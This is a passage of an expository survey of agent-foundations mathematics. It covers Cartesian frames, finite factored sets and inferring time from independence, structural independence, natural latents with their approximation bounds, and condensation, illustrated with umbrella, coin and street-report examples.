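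A subagent can be as strong as the larger agent. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. The team of Alice and Bob has two options, cake and pie, and Alice is a subagent of the team. But if Alice commits to deciding for herself, she has the same two options as the team, so the team's frame is also a subagent of Alice's. Garrabrant found that two frames can be subagents of each other without being equivalent.

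### Getting time from a table without a clock

A frame does not include turns or time. Garrabrant derives time with an operation called externalizing, which moves a decision from the agent to the environment. In Shah's example, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then chooses a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalize her first decision, the columns fix it, and the remaining agent has a plan for each case. This agent is a subagent of the original agent. Internalizing moves a decision from the environment to the agent.

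Together, the two operations give another test for observation. Shah reports that an agent observes a property exactly when internalizing and then externalizing it returns the original frame, ignoring duplicates. The unseen-weather frame fails this test. If we internalize the weather, the agent chooses both weather and umbrella, which gives four rows and one column. If we then externalize the weather, the columns determine it again, but the agent now has a plan for each kind of weather, so the result is the seen-weather frame. The seen-weather frame passes the test because the same two steps return the same frame.

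Garrabrant's main example of time is a game in which Yosef and Zoe produce a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and each sees the digits chosen so far. The worlds are the eight possible numbers. Zoe has four policies: choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit, or choose the opposite of it. Yosef has eight, because he has two choices for the first digit and, for each, four ways to choose the third in response to Zoe's.

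In this frame, Yosef does not observe Zoe's digit. An agent can observe only what every column fixes, and in the column where Zoe copies him, her digit is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. The definition is right about Yosef as a whole, since he can't make his first digit depend on hers. But he can make his third digit depend on her digit, and the frame as it stands doesn't show this.

If we now externalize the first digit, each column fixes both that digit and Zoe's policy. After we remove duplicates, four columns remain, one for each combination of the first two digits. Yosef has 16 options, one for each way of making the third digit depend on the first two. He observes Zoe's digit but no longer controls the first digit.

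| Digits externalized | Yosef's options | Columns | Digits he controls | Digits he observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | first and third | none |
| First | 16 | 4 | third | first and second |
| First and third | 1 | 8 | none | all three |

Yosef has more options after losing control of the first digit because he then has to plan for both of its values. When he chooses the digit himself, he only needs a plan for the one he will choose. If he chooses 0, what he would have done after a 1 makes no difference, so policies that differ only in that respect are duplicates. When the environment chooses the digit, he has four possible ways to respond to Zoe after a 0 and four after a 1, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 options.

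Garrabrant proves that this exchange of control for observation is general. Suppose we sort the complete histories of the world, for each of a series of times, by what has happened up to then. Externalizing everything up to a later time rather than an earlier one never adds to what the agent controls or takes away from what it observes. Control can't grow because the later agent is part of a team with the decisions already made, and the whole team can ensure anything that one of its members can.

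We can recover the order of moves from the matrix even if nobody labels it. If we externalize the third digit instead of the first, Yosef still chooses the first digit and Zoe may still copy it, so he doesn't observe hers. Moving the first digit into the environment does make her digit observable. This difference shows that Yosef chooses the first digit before Zoe moves and the third digit after.

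*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares this with a problem in game theory. A game tree shows who moves when and what they know at the time. Game theorists can convert the tree into a table with a row or column for each complete strategy, and Garrabrant wants to recover the tree from the table. He also compares this task with Pearl's methods for inferring influence from statistics.

The derivation needs two inputs that the theory doesn't supply. Someone has to choose which properties to externalize, in this case the digits, and someone has to write down the rows. Yosef's rows leave out every policy in which his first digit depends on Zoe's, and the order comes from that omission. A theory of histories specifies the order of events directly, whereas a frame derives it from an assumption about what the agent can choose, so the order may be wrong if the list of options is wrong.

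### What stays primitive

The theory takes free choice as given and does not explain why an agent has the options it has. Shah notes that frames therefore don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws, under which only one thing can happen. He sees them as a model of agency from the inside, to be used once someone has decided to treat part of the world as making choices.

The definition of a frame doesn't rule out poor choices about what to treat as an agent. Shah gives an example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does and neutral otherwise. By trapping sunlight, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is either neutral or hot, although Shah doesn't think anyone should model it as an agent. He also warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents in a neural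 network. He values frames as a precise way to compare different boundaries around an agent.

A frame also takes as given what would happen under the options the agent doesn't choose. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The frame for this choice has two rows and one column, with 5 and 10 in its cells. But the frame doesn't show how an agent that is certain it will take the ten could work out the 5.

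Any one frame divides agent from environment as sharply as AIXI does. Unlike in AIXI, though, the set of worlds comes first, and the same set can have many frames. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* therefore treats each division as a way of describing the world, in the hope that notions such as control and observation will depend less on exactly where the boundary lies.

A frame also lets an agent's later behaviour depart from its choice. In a theory of histories, the policy supplies every action, so lightning can't change how a person makes decisions. In a frame, the lightning can be a column, and in that column's worlds the person can behave in a way that none of their plans called for, because the function that combines rows and columns can give any world.

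Frames contain no probabilities or utilities. Garrabrant describes them as a theory of what an agent could do, which others might later extend to what it does or should do. Utilities look easy to add, because a payoff function assigns a number to each world. In the seen-weather frame, "carry only in rain" then gives 0.8 in rain and 1 in sun, and no row does better in either column. In the unseen-weather frame, the better row depends on the chance of rain, which the frame doesn't include. Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities over the columns among their topics for future work.

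Logical uncertainty is a harder problem. An agent that hasn't yet worked out 7 × 9 may need to consider 42 as a possible answer, but 7 × 9 isn't 42 in any possible world. Kosoy and Appel allow for this by including computational universes with wrong answers. Frames start from a set of possible worlds, and Garrabrant considered it a major open problem to extend them to agents that don't yet know which worlds are possible. He left it unsolved when he turned to partitions.

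## What does a theory assume when it starts from partitions of a finite set?

Garrabrant moved on from frames because the function at the centre of each one "was itself derived, but not treated that way", as he told Filan. Part of the problem was easy to fix, since a function is a relation that links each input to exactly one output. But each input to this function is a pair, whose structure lets us change the agent's half without changing the environment's. Frames assume this freedom without analysing it, and Garrabrant wanted to state it as a condition on a set of possibilities.

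His condition uses partitions. A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element of the set. No factor may have just one part, because such a partition doesn't distinguish between any elements. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

The sizes of the factors multiply to the size of the set. A set of five elements therefore has only one factorization, with a single factor of five parts. A set of six has 61 factorizations, and a set of eight has 1,681. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these numbers until Garrabrant added one in April 2021.

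### Four ways to factor four worlds

The set of four umbrella worlds has four factorizations. One has a single factor, the question of which world is actual. The other three each combine two of three yes-or-no questions: whether it rains, whether the person carries an umbrella, and whether the umbrella matches the weather.

The factor history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part of the partition an element belongs to. In Garrabrant's terms, two partitions are orthogonal if their factor histories share no factor. One partition is before another if its factor history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before if it is a proper subset.

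| Factors | Orthogonal questions | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Which world? | none | all three questions at the same time |
| Weather, carrying | weather and carrying | both strictly before matching |
| Weather, matching | weather and matching | both strictly before carrying |
| Carrying, matching | carrying and matching | both strictly before weather |

Suppose the factors are weather and matching. The factor history of weather then contains only weather. We need both factors to know whether the person carries an umbrella, so weather comes strictly before carrying. This suits a person who looks outside first, because what they do depends on both the weather and their attentiveness.

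None of these definitions uses a clock. *Factored space models* defends the word "time" by imagining a process that reveals the factors' answers one by one, in any order. If X is before Y, the process settles X no later than Y, whatever the order.

A factorization also determines what stays the same when something else changes. The set of four worlds alone doesn't determine whether a person carrying an umbrella in the rain would still have it if the weather were changed to sun. If the factors are weather and carrying, the person still has the umbrella. If they are weather and matching, the match stays fixed, so the person leaves the umbrella at home.

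*Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a larger example in which this order agrees with ordinary time. In the Game of Life, the starting board determines every later board, so each starting cell can serve as a factor with two parts, alive and dead. Whether a cell is alive after one step depends on nine starting cells, the cell itself and its eight neighbours. After two steps it depends on 25, which include those nine. The cell's state after one step is therefore strictly before its state after two.

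But a cell's state after one step is not before the state of a distant cell after two steps, because neither factor history contains the other. Garrabrant compares factor histories to past light cones in physics, which contain everything that could have influenced an event.

### The fundamental theorem

Orthogonality resembles independence but needs no probabilities. To connect the two, Garrabrant considers the distributions that respect a factorization, meaning those in which the factors are independent:

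P(s) = P(s's part in factor 1) × P(s's part in factor 2) × …, over all the factors

For example, if the factors are the weather and whether someone carries an umbrella, a 0.25 chance of rain and a 0.4 chance of carrying an umbrella give a 0.1 chance of both.

Conditional orthogonality is more complicated, because new information can link factors that were unrelated. Suppose again that the factors are weather and carrying, and we learn that the umbrella is carried exactly when it rains. Only two worlds remain, rain with an umbrella and sun without one, so weather now determines carrying even though the two have no factor in common.

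Garrabrant therefore defines a conditional factor history. If E is the set of elements that are still possible, the conditional factor history of X given E is the smallest set H of factors that passes two tests:

- Within E, the factors in H settle the answer to X.
- Take any two elements of E. If we combine one element's answers for the factors in H with the other element's answers for the remaining factors, the result is also in E.

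In the example, X is the weather and E contains the two matching worlds. The weather factor alone passes the first test but fails the second, because combining the weather from the rainy world with the carrying factor from the sunny one gives rain without an umbrella, which is not in E. So H has to contain both factors. The same is true when X is the question about carrying, so the two conditional factor histories overlap.

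X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for each part of Z, their conditional factor histories have no factor in common. In the Game of Life, two cells whose factor histories overlap become orthogonal once we know the states of the starting cells in the overlap. Garrabrant also uses this relation to restate the definition of a subagent.

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is that X is orthogonal to Y given Z exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that respects the factorization.

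Orthogonality implies independence because questions that depend on separate independent sources can't carry information about each other. The converse is harder to prove, and Garrabrant's proof took about eight pages. The word "every" is essential, since two questions can be independent under a single distribution only because of its exact probabilities. Suppose we toss two fair coins. Whether they match is independent of how the first coin lands, even though a match depends partly on that coin. This holds only because the second coin is exactly fair. If the second coin landed heads 51% of the time, the probability of a match would be 0.51 when the first coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails.

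*Factored space models* gives almost the same example but mistakenly makes the first coin unfair. That coin is then still independent of whether the two coins match, and only the second coin becomes dependent on it.

The paper also strengthens the theorem by showing that partitions are orthogonal if they remain independent under every sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities. Independence amounts to a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the factors' parts, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. The partitions are therefore independent in all distributions that respect the factorization, which makes them orthogonal.

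Garrabrant treats independence in data as a sign of orthogonality because he assumes that the true probabilities are in "general position", meaning that partitions are not independent by coincidence.

### Inferring that the weather comes before the umbrella

Suppose the probability that it rains and a person carries an umbrella is 0.2, that it rains and they don't is 0.05, that it's sunny and they do is 0.15, and that it's sunny and they don't is 0.6. The weather and carrying an umbrella are then dependent. Pearl's methods can't determine from these two variables alone whether the weather influences carrying, carrying influences the weather, or something else influences both.

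But this person's umbrella matches the weather on 80% of rainy days and on 80% of sunny days, so weather is independent of matching. According to an argument in Garrabrant's talk, that is enough to show that weather comes before carrying. The talk uses two bits and gives no probabilities. Translated to the umbrella, the proof goes as follows:

1. Weather and matching are independent, so we take them to be orthogonal. Their factor histories then have no factor in common.
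2. Anyone who knows carrying and matching can work out the weather. So every factor in the history of weather is also in the history of carrying or of matching.
3. None of them is in the history of matching, so they are all in the history of carrying. Weather is therefore before carrying, or at the same time.
4. Matching is uncertain, so its factor history is not empty. Weather and carrying together settle matching, so each factor in its history is also in that of weather or of carrying.
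5. None of those factors is in the history of weather. The history of carrying therefore contains at least one factor that the history of weather lacks, and weather is strictly before carrying.

Garrabrant's proof allows the factors to be unknown, and they may divide up a larger hidden set instead of these four worlds. A function assigns an observable world to each element of the hidden set. He accepts a conclusion about time only if it holds in every such model that fits the known facts about orthogonality.

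The assumption about coincidences is essential, however. A model in which carrying comes first could produce the same four probabilities if the person carried an umbrella 35% of the time and the chance of rain was 4/7 when they carried one and 1/13 when they didn't. But a small change to any one of these three numbers would make weather and matching dependent. If weather and matching are the factors, they stay independent whatever the chance of rain or of a match.

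The method can also fail to find an order that exists. Suppose the person carries an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 40% of sunny ones. The natural model has three factors: the weather, what the person would do in rain, and what they would do in sun. Weather is strictly before carrying in this model too. But carrying now matches the weather on 80% of rainy days and only 60% of sunny ones. No two of the three questions (the weather, carrying, and whether they match) are independent, so the argument can't be applied.

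More variables allow longer chains of inference. Suppose a doorman notes whether the person from the first example has an umbrella, and sometimes gets it wrong. The note depends on both weather and matching, but once we know whether the person really carried an umbrella, the note is independent of each of them. Garrabrant (2021) works through a case with the same structure in *Finite Factored Sets: Inferring Time*. It follows that weather comes before carrying, and carrying before the note.

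Garrabrant's method has some precedent. *Factored space models* credits Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens with earlier work on inferring causes from independences between functions of variables, but that work was limited to two binary variables.

### Which concepts are basic

If we exchange weather and matching in the umbrella proof, we find that matching also comes strictly before carrying. The set of four worlds gave no reason to treat weather or matching as more basic than carrying, but the probabilities do. They fit a person who pays attention on four days out of five, whatever the weather.

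Garrabrant hopes this can help with an old puzzle about artificial concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. We can define "grue" to cover green zeros and blue ones, and then describe every symbol by its number and whether it is grue. In that vocabulary, "blue" looks like the artificial concept. But if the number is independent of colour but not of grueness, the proof shows that colour comes strictly before grueness. In this sense, data can support the claim that blue is the more primitive concept.

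He suggested to Filan that individual neurons in a neural network might, like grueness, be mixtures of quantities that are simpler to think about. He offered this as a reason for hope, but did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly to networks.

### Variables as nothing but information

Garrabrant disagrees with Pearl mainly about what a variable is. A causal graph has a point for each variable, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second variable responds to the first. Garrabrant's view, which he calls "variable non-realism", is that nothing about a variable is real beyond its information content. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit divide up the possible worlds in the same way, so they are a single partition, and on this view it makes no sense to ask which of them a heating system responds to. A causal graph could have a separate point for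 each, and someone would then have to decide which one the arrow to the heating system starts from.

A defender of graphs could point out that two thermometers are different things even if they always agree, because someone could break one of them. A factored set can represent this possibility only if it contains worlds in which the thermometers disagree, which makes them different partitions. So whoever chooses the set of worlds decides which differences partitions can represent. Garrabrant's method doesn't need Pearl's list of variables, but it still needs the set of observable worlds. If those worlds differ only in whether the person gets wet, no partition of them can recover the weather.

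A theory that doesn't start from a list of variables has many more variables to handle. Pearl can draw five yes-or-no variables as five points in a graph. Those variables distinguish 32 worlds, which have more than 10²⁶ partitions, and Garrabrant treats every partition as a variable. Many of these variables determine others, as weather and carrying together determine matching, and causal graphs handle such relationships poorly.

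*Factored space models* shows the difficulty with an average. Let X be the energies of all the particles in a gas, let Y be their mean, and let Z be the reading of a thermometer that measures the mean with some random error. Three facts hold:

- Given the mean, the individual energies add nothing about the reading.
- Given the individual energies, the mean adds nothing about the reading, because the energies already settle the mean.
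- The energies and the mean together do carry information about the reading.

No causal graph implies exactly these facts. Under the rules for reading independences from a graph, the first two facts would make the reading independent of the energies and the mean together, which contradicts the third. The obvious graph, with arrows from the energies to the mean and from the mean to the reading, implies the first fact but not the second.

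A factored set can capture all three. Its factors are the energy of each particle and the thermometer's error. Given the mean, only the error still affects the reading, and the energies don't depend on the error. Given the energies, the mean is fixed, so its conditional factor history is empty and can't overlap with anything.

Garrabrant wanted a theory that handles such cases because of a problem about agents. A Go player predicts what a move will lead to, chooses the move because of the prediction, and so brings about the result. If we treat the prediction as a copy of the result, the arrows run in a circle from result to prediction to choice and back to result, which Pearl's graphs don't allow.

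Garrabrant suggests treating the prediction as a coarser version of the result. The player may foresee that the move will win a corner without foreseeing where every stone will end up. Whatever determines the detailed result also determines the coarse one, so the coarse one never comes later. The order can then run from the coarse result to the choice to the detailed result without circularity.

This works only for a prediction that is right at its own level of detail. Filan objected that guesses can be wrong, in which case they are not a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but answered that a high-level model can still treat the connection as exact. The theory doesn't mark any partition as an agent, and Garrabrant admitted that he was a little more confused than before about how to define an agent.

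### The same theory with random variables

*Factored space models* rebuilds the theory in the language of statistics. In Garrabrant's original version, we start with a set and look for ways to factor it. In the 2024 version, we start with the factors, finite sets Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, and form their product, the set of all lists with one entry from each. Partitions reappear as random variables on this product. For example, the variable that is 1 when the person gets wet and 0 otherwise divides the worlds into two parts, and if we ignore the labels 1 and 0, we are left with a partition. Orthogonality becomes "structural independence", and the order becomes "structural time".

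The change is partly one of presentation, since the elements of a factored set can already be listed by their coordinates, but it makes clearer that the factors are the primitive objects. The paper also proves that X is before Y exactly when everything structurally independent of Y is structurally independent of X. All the facts about independence in a factored space therefore determine the order of its variables.

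The paper also shows how to turn any causal graph into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A graph with an arrow from weather to carrying gives the three factors already described, for the weather, the response to rain and the response to sun. In the factored space built from a graph, two of the graph's variables are structurally independent exactly when the graph implies they are independent. One variable is strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The reverse conversion isn't always possible, as the example of the energies, the mean and the reading shows.

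### Coincidences, coarse views and infinite sets

The assumption that probabilities contain no coincidences fails in a very ordinary case, when all four umbrella worlds are equally likely. Weather is then independent of matching, so weather comes strictly before carrying. But carrying is also independent of matching, so by the same argument carrying comes strictly before weather. These two orders contradict each other, so no factored set fits all the independences.

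Someone who knows nothing about the weather or the person might well assign exactly these probabilities. Garrabrant told Filan that his theory and Pearl's both have difficulty with probabilities such as one half. He proposed adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two factors can be swapped, but didn't know whether a version of the fundamental theorem would still hold.

A second limit is that the data may show little of the hidden structure. Suppose there are ten hidden yes-or-no factors, which give 1,024 hidden elements, and an observer can tell apart only 20 worlds. If the function from hidden elements to observable worlds is random, the observer will probably find only trivial independences. For example, once a question has been answered, it is independent of any coarser version of itself. The methods used on the umbrella example would then have no nontrivial independences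 to use.

Garrabrant has suggested that the exact probabilities might still be informative. Ten yes-or-no factors have only ten probabilities that can vary, while an arbitrary distribution over 20 worlds has 19. Most distributions therefore can't come from ten such factors, so finding one that can would tell us something about its source. He left open how to use this, and whether any general procedure can decide if a given order follows from a given list of facts about orthogonality.

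The restriction to finite sets excludes quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, but it is hard to drop. In an infinite sequence of coin tosses, with one factor for each toss, whether there are only finitely many heads doesn't depend on the first toss, or even on the first million. Any set of factors that determines the answer still determines it after some are removed, so no smallest set exists and the factor history is undefined.

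The fundamental theorem fails too. If the tosses are independent, "all heads" and "all tails" can't both have positive probability. So the answer to at least one of these questions is "no" with certainty, which makes the two questions independent in every distribution that respects the factors. But each of them depends on every toss, so Garrabrant doesn't want to call them orthogonal.

*Countably Factored Spaces* (2021) allows infinitely many factors by admitting only topologically well-behaved partitions. It proves that orthogonality implies independence, but not the converse. Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024, revised April 2025) extends both directions of the theorem to any family of independent sources, finite or infinite. Mayer starts with a reference distribution and ignores events with probability zero under it. This removes the problem with the coin tosses. If the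 tosses are independent, the question of whether only finitely many land heads has the same answer with probability 1, so its factor history is empty.

In exchange, Mayer's theory has to assume from the start which events have probability zero in the reference distribution, because the factor history depends on this. In a finite factored set, we can define orthogonality before we mention any distribution. Mayer proves by a counterexample that no single choice of factor history is right for every reference distribution, so his theory can't avoid the dependence.

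Mayer also extends the umbrella argument to numbers. If V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂, and this is not a coincidence, then V₁ influences V₂, either directly or through other variables. The result requires each variable in the underlying causal model to have some randomness of its own. Suppose V₁ is the temperature outdoors and V₂ is the number of degrees a heater adds indoors, so that their sum is the indoor temperature. If the indoor temperature is independent of the outdoor one, we can conclude that the outdoor temperature influences the heater. Mayer calls this a toy setting and leaves to future work a general method for discovering causes from data.

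## What does a theory assume when it starts from random variables?

Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents starts from random variables with a joint distribution. They use independence to work out which concepts one agent can translate into another's, while Garrabrant uses it to work out which questions are more basic than others.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two random variables, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of their values. Each agent explains these observations with a latent variable, which is a variable in the agent's model that the agent doesn't observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. If it is, the value of Bob's latent determines the value of hers.

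Two theories can predict exactly the same observations and have completely different internal structures, a point popularized by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Statisticians face a similar problem in factor analysis, which explains many measurements, such as scores on different tests, by a few hidden factors, such as verbal ability. Peeters (2026) points out in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that some ambiguity about the hidden factors remains even if we know how many there are and have removed the best-known sources of ambiguity.

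### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two people who live on the same street each write a report that correctly states whether it rained that day. Each flips a coin to decide whether to write in pen or pencil. The reports are the observables X₁ and X₂. They share the information about whether it rained, and each writer's choice of pen or pencil is private noise.

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if it screens them off from each other:

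P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The weather mediates between the two reports, because someone who already knows the weather learns nothing about the second report from the first. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, since a good model should explain every connection between the observables.

A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The weather is redundant too, because either report alone reveals it. In a photograph of a bicycle, colour is redundant because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant.

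We can compare latents by their entropy, the average amount of information in a variable. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the entropy of the weather is

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.881 bits

| Latent | Mediates? | Redundant? | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | no | yes | 0 |
| Weather | yes | yes | 0.881 |
| Weather, and the first writer's pen or pencil | yes | no | 1.881 |
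| Everything in both reports | yes | no | 2.881 |

The second report doesn't reveal what the first writer used, so the third latent isn't redundant. The weather contains the least information of any latent that mediates and the most of any that is redundant. By the theorem below, every natural latent has this property.

### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

The central theorem is that every redundant latent is a function of every mediating one. For two observables and no errors, the proof is short:

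1. Let Λ be a latent that mediates, and let Λ′ be a redundant one, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix any value λ of Λ. Given λ, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well.
3. Take any value v, and let p be the probability that Λ′ = v, given λ. This happens exactly when f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v. Each of these also has probability p, and they are independent, so p = p × p.
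4. The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. Given λ, every value of Λ′ is therefore either impossible or certain, and exactly one is certain.
5. Anyone who knows Λ can therefore work out Λ′.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and since Bob's latent mediates, hers is a function of his. For example, Bob's latent might combine the weather with whether the first writer used a pen or a pencil. Anyone who knows its value also knows the weather. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in the labels of their values.

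Wentworth and Lorell also prove that among latents that mediate, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first report as his latent, because someone who has read it learns nothing more about it from the second. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use the second report, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and is therefore redundant. If Alice instead used the weather together with the first writer's pen or pencil, Bob could use the weather together with the second writer's, and nobody could recover her latent from his.

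Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. Each variable alone must determine the latent, and the two variables must be independent once we know it. For example, someone might carry an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of sunny ones. All four combinations of weather and umbrella occur, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either one alone. But a constant doesn't mediate between weather and umbrella, because the two are dependent, so this pair has no exact natural latent.

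### Street reports with mistakes

The same problem arises if each writer of a street report independently gets the weather wrong 1% of the time. Any combination of reports is then possible, so no exact natural latent exists, although the reports are almost as informative as before. A theory that covered only the exact case would rarely apply to real data. Wentworth and Lorell describe handling approximation as a major piece missing from their earlier work.

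They measure both kinds of error in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the information that one observable still gives about the other to someone who knows Λ. The redundancy error ε_red is an upper limit on the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing any one observable. For two observables, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ.

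In the example, the true weather mediates exactly between the two reports, and a single report leaves 0.076 bits of uncertainty about the weather. If Alice's latent is the true weather and Bob's latent also mediates exactly, his latent leaves at most 0.152 bits of uncertainty about hers. By comparison, someone who knows only that the chance of rain is 0.3 has 0.881 bits of uncertainty about the weather.

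Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, the two results will almost certainly agree, so the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent once it is known. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own result without error.

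The error bounds depend on how we group the data. A single roll of a loaded die is weak evidence of its bias, and the error bound grows with the number of observables, so treating each of a thousand rolls as a separate observable gives a poor bound. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other gives a much better bound, because each batch gives a good estimate of the bias.

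### Latents that no observable settles

Wentworth and Lorell's original definition was looser. It requires a latent to mediate, but each observable only has to screen off the latent from the other observable, so after seeing either one, we learn nothing more about the latent from the other. They call such latents stochastic, and use "deterministic" for latents that each observable determines.

A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025; ∃ means "there exists") gives the example of a mirror that fogs up and a person who gets goose pimples at almost exactly the same temperatures. Either sign gives nearly all the information about the temperature that both give together, so the temperature is approximately a stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because neither sign reveals the exact temperature. But whether the temperature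 is in the range where the mirror fogs up is approximately a deterministic natural latent.

Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because a researcher only has to find three variables, each of which screens off the other two from each other. But deterministic latents give a stronger guarantee about translation, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. This is easy to prove when there is no approximation error. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof of the approximate case, and in August they published their own. Harwood and Gillen (2026) found a fatal flaw in that proof after working through it for about 20 hours, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*.

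Lorell worked on the problem with AI models for about a month. In August 2026 he published a proof in the proof-checking language Lean and announced it in *Redux* (2026). The proof covers any two observables with finitely many values. It shows that for every stochastic latent, some function of the observables is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic latent's.

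A factor of 1,771 is too large to be very useful in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, there is a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.771 bits. In the example of the accurate street reports, a constant latent, which explains nothing, has an error of only 0.881 bits. But readers soon lowered the factor to below 100 and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5.

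The bound applies to the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors. A stricter theorem would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and would limit only its redundancy error. Claude Opus 5 disproved this version with a counterexample, which a reader posted under Lorell's announcement. In it, X₁ is a fair coin flip, and X₂ usually matches it. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise reveals nothing. It mediates slightly better than a constant, so a constant doesn't meet the mediation requirement. Every other deterministic latent has at least 100 times the stochastic latent's redundancy error, and this factor grows without limit as the probability of revealing X₁ shrinks.

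The September 2025 paper uses only deterministic latents, so its theorems never depended on the flawed proof.

### Agents as holders of models

The theory takes as given a division of the data into observables and their joint distribution. It has no actions, rewards or goals, and no boundary between an agent and its environment. It also doesn't model learning, because it assumes that Alice and Bob have already arrived at the same predictions.

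An agent appears only as the holder of a model, and the holder doesn't need to be an agent. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same theorem to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory makes the same predictions and explains every connection between those parts. If the old theory's concepts are natural latents over the two parts, they are functions of the new theory's latents. A scientist could therefore check whether a concept is likely to survive in a future theory without knowing what that theory will be.

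The result guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it doesn't give a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents who want to talk still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee also covers only information that appears in more than one place. For example, the first writer may care a great deal about her pen, but Bob can explain the connection between the reports without it.

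### Dividing shared information into concepts

A natural latent is a single variable with no internal structure, but what two observations share may consist of several concepts, some more general than others. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes this lack of structure as the main limitation of information theory as a theory of concepts: it can characterize what information a representation preserves, but explains little about how its parts fit together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also starts from a collection of random variables and uses entropy, but it divides the information into many latents.

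*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains its theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any question the visitor asked. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches. Information relevant to two questions belongs in one notebook with both tags, because if two notebooks each held a copy, the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asked both questions. In the mathematical theory, the answers are the given variables and the notebooks are the latent variables.

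In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two options for that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. One word contains two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Two words together contain only three bits because they share a topic.

| How the latents store the information | Cost of a question about words 1 and 2 |
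|---|---|
| Each word separately | 4 bits |
| The topic once, with tags for all three words, and each choice separately | 3 bits |
| The topic with tags for words 2 and 3 only, so word 1 needs its own copy | 4 bits |

A condensation is perfect if the cost of every set of questions equals the entropy of the answers, as in the second row. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree when each latent is taken together with all the more general latents above it, meaning those that carry all its tags and more. Single latents need not match one to one. With Kirchner's words, for example, one person might record the choice as 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while another records 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Neither record determines the other, but either one together with the topic determines the word, and so the other record.

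*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of this theorem. In the street reports example, a condensation has a latent for the weather, tagged with both reports, and a latent for each writer's pen or pencil, tagged only with that writer's report. The natural latent is just the weather latent. Condensation also keeps the private noise, here the pen or pencil, because its latents must be enough to reconstruct every given variable.

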